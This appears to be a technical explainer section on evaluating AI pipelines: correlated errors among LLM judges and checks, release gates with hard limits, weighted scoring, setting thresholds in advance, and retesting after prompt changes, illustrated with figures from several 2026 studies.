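In this model, the first check misses 30% of errors, the second misses 51% of the errors that reach it, and the third misses 62% of those that remain. If every check misses some of the same errors, adding more checks will not catch them. These percentages are theoretical, but real checks can be at least as dependent on one another.

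*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared how Jev, a classifier that writes no text, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged whether 495 claims were supported by their sources. Both models were wrong on the same 66 claims, whereas independent errors would have overlapped on about 22. Of the 198 unsupported claims, Jev accepted 46 and Astra accepted 28, and the published results imply that both accepted 24 of the same claims. Requiring both models to accept a claim would therefore have reduced Astra's 28 false acceptances only to 24, compared with 6 or 7 if the errors had been independent.

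Larger groups have the same problem. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), all four AI models missed the same 38.8% of 1,191 synthetic images, compared with the roughly 10% expected if their errors had been independent. Redundancy can still help. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that majority votes among three or five AI-written programs achieved about 43% of the reliability gain expected from independent programs, but less than 30% when the same model wrote all the programs.

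Sometimes the shared cause of errors is outside the models. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) describes an audit of 220 company filings in which four models all found no threshold in the debt covenants. On closer reading, 16 of the filings did contain one. All 16 errors came from a pipeline rule that the models shared, so changing or adding models wouldn't have fixed them.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on safety engineering at the Large Hadron Collider, treats such a cause separately. Let *q*₀ be the chance that one cause defeats both of two barriers, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ their chances of failing independently otherwise. The chance that both fail is then

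*q*₀ + (1 − *q*₀)*q*₁*q*₂

If two barriers each fail independently 1% of the time, both fail in 0.01% of cases. But if something that makes both fail, such as the OCR software misreading a dose, happens in just 0.1% of cases, the rate rises to about 0.11%, eleven times as high.

A team can avoid the multiplication by auditing records after the last automatic check. In the example of 10,000 documents, 670 wrong drafts passed the format checks. The remaining checks sent 500 of these to reviewers and accepted about 170, so together they missed about 25%. This estimate includes any dependence between the checks. To reduce that dependence, the team can look at which checks missed each error found in the audit and whether the misses had a common cause.

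### When two layers disagree

Layers can also disagree because they measure different things. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes an automatic gate for releases of a marketing chatbot. A new version has to meet five limits:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed without problems | at least 80% |
| Context kept in research conversations | at least 90% |
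| Time within which 95% of answers arrive | under 15 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% |
| Answers with evidence, where they need it | at least 80% |

Maiorano showed two people 60 answers without the verdicts from the automatic tests. The tests had passed 40 of the answers and failed 20. One person agreed with the tests on 40 of the 60 answers and the other on 38. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.167 for the first person and 0.000 for the second.

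The published figures imply these counts:

| | Accepted, of 40 that the tests passed | Accepted, of 20 that the tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 34 (85%) | 14 (70%) |
| Person 2 | 36 (90%) | 18 (90%) |

The second person accepted exactly the same share of both groups, so knowing the automatic verdict wouldn't have helped predict that person's verdict.

Part of the reason is that 16 of the 20 failures were for answers that took too long. People who read only the text can't see the delay, and a slow answer may be correct. The other 4 involved problems with the route through the software or with extracting the measurements. An LLM judge, which was also given only the text, accepted 13 of the 20 failed answers. It rejected 9 of the 40 passed answers for faults such as inventing product features or being cut off.

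Maiorano concludes that the automatic tests and the readers complement each other. That is plausible, but the tests and readers would also show low agreement if the tests were bad at recognising good answers. Only four failures were for reasons other than speed, which is too few to distinguish between these explanations. The two readers also agreed only modestly with each other (kappa 0.359).

A better comparison would check each layer against a reference for the same property, such as a clock for the speed test and human judgment for the content test. The final report should keep the two results separate. If it merges them into a single "pass", a reader can't tell whether a rejected answer was wrong or late. In the 10,000-document example, counting the 200 format failures as factual errors would create the same confusion.

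### Hard limits and weighted scores

Maiorano's gate promotes a version only if it meets all five limits. It rejects a version if any measure falls below 70% of its limit, and sends smaller shortfalls to the team for a decision. In 38 test runs, the gate rejected two. Both had completed every task, but only 50% of the answers that needed evidence included any.

An equally weighted average could easily have hidden this. Both runs met the speed test, so if that counts as 100%, their average score was (100 + 100 + 100 + 97 + 50)/5 = 89.4%. When Maiorano repeated the decisions without the evidence measure, the gate promoted both versions. Two rejections are too few to judge the value of the other four measures.

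A system can use a weighted score as well as hard limits. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, does this in GovLLM, software that chooses among models according to how well they meet regulatory criteria. Each criterion *i* has a score *s*ᵢ, a weight *w*ᵢ and a minimum θᵢ. The total is

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

but a model is eligible only if every *s*ᵢ is at least θᵢ. The total then ranks the models that remain, just as average accuracy ranked the triage pipelines that met the limit on missed emergencies.

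A hard limit is only as reliable as the scores it is applied to, and GovLLM's scores come from small LLM judges. On 49 test cases, these judges gave the expected answers to between 51.5% and 69.1% of yes/no questions, depending on the judge. Changing the order of the questions lowered the best judge's agreement by about 11 points, so a model could pass or fail a minimum because of question order.

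### Setting thresholds in advance

A team that chooses its limits after seeing the results can always find some that the pipeline meets. The bias can also be unintentional. Do Rosario and Atef combined their two models by sending claims to Astra when Jev's confidence was below a threshold. Accuracy was 75.8% when they chose the threshold on the same claims they used for scoring, but 74.1% when they chose it on other claims. READY avoids this problem by testing a frozen threshold on held-out cases.

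Maiorano based the 80% limit for completed tasks on the 92–95% that earlier versions had achieved, minus a safety margin. This is a sensible way to detect a sudden decline, but it doesn't show that users can tolerate one failed task in five. A hospital should instead base its limits on the harm that different errors cause, and may find that its current pipeline doesn't meet them.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes rules for auditing the errors that clinicians and an LLM make on the same cases. The hospital sets limits before the audit, with a stricter one for cases that could cause serious harm. If the confidence interval includes the limit, the audit is too small to show whether the limit is met, and the hospital must check more cases or restrict where it uses the model.

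Suppose the limit on the residual error rate for the 10,000 documents was 3.5%. The estimate of 2.7% is below the limit, but the interval of 1.9% to 4.1% includes it, so the team hasn't yet shown that the pipeline meets it. If the auditors kept finding 2% wrong, they would need to read about 1,250 accepted records instead of 500 to bring the whole interval below 3.5%, even if the team knew the reviewers' catch rate exactly. Until then, the team could have people review the kinds of document in which errors would do the most harm.

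### Testing again after a change

An assessment applies to the version of the pipeline that the team tested. *When "Better" Prompts Hurt* (Commey, 2026) shows how a change that looks like an improvement can make some results worse. Commey tested two small open models on 50 cases, first with task-specific prompts and then with general rules added, such as outputting only what the user requested and citing sources.

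| Cases passed | Llama 3 8B, before → after | Qwen 2.5 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data (20) | 20 → 18 | 20 → 20 |
| Answering from sources (15) | 14 → 12 | 14 → 13 |
| Following instructions (15) | 8 → 10 | 7 → 8 |
| Total (50) | 42 → 40 | 41 → 41 |

Llama's pass rate on extraction fell from 100% to 90%. In both failures, the model wrapped its JSON in code fences, although the new rules prohibited this. Its answers from sources also got worse because it added claims the sources didn't support, but it followed instructions more often. Qwen's total stayed the same only because a loss on one task cancelled a gain on another.

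Commey then added the parts of the new prompt separately. Adding only a general system message changed nothing, while adding only the rules caused the drop in extraction. Each result was identical in five repeated runs, so random variation doesn't explain the differences. However, two failures in 20 cases are too few to estimate how often the problem would occur elsewhere, and the models are old and small. The study is good evidence that teams need to test prompt changes, but not that general rules usually do harm.

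A similar change could affect the 10,000 documents in a surprising way. Suppose a new prompt makes another 1,000 records fail the format checks, spread evenly over the reviewed and accepted groups, and staff do them all correctly by hand:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Documents done by hand | 200 | 1,200 |
| Correct model drafts | 91.3% | 82.0% |
| Correct final outputs | 97.3% | 97.6% |

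The final accuracy rises slightly because people do more of the work. A team that looked only at that figure might keep the new prompt, even though staff have six times as many documents to process by hand and may start making mistakes under the extra load.

Commey recommends running the full set of tests after every change to the prompt or the model, and using a fixed model version where the provider offers one. An unannounced update can alter a pipeline that the team hasn't touched. GovLLM requires a model to pass a test and get a person's approval before it goes into use. If the model's scores later fall below a limit, the software suspends it until it passes again.

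After a change of model, the team needs to audit a new sample of accepted records and seed new errors based on the new model's mistakes, as well as rerun the automatic tests. The new model may make errors that are harder to spot, so the reviewers' old catch rate of 80% and the judge's measured error rates may no longer apply. If the catch rate fell to 60%, the same 400 overrides would mean that reviewers had missed about 267 errors instead of 100.
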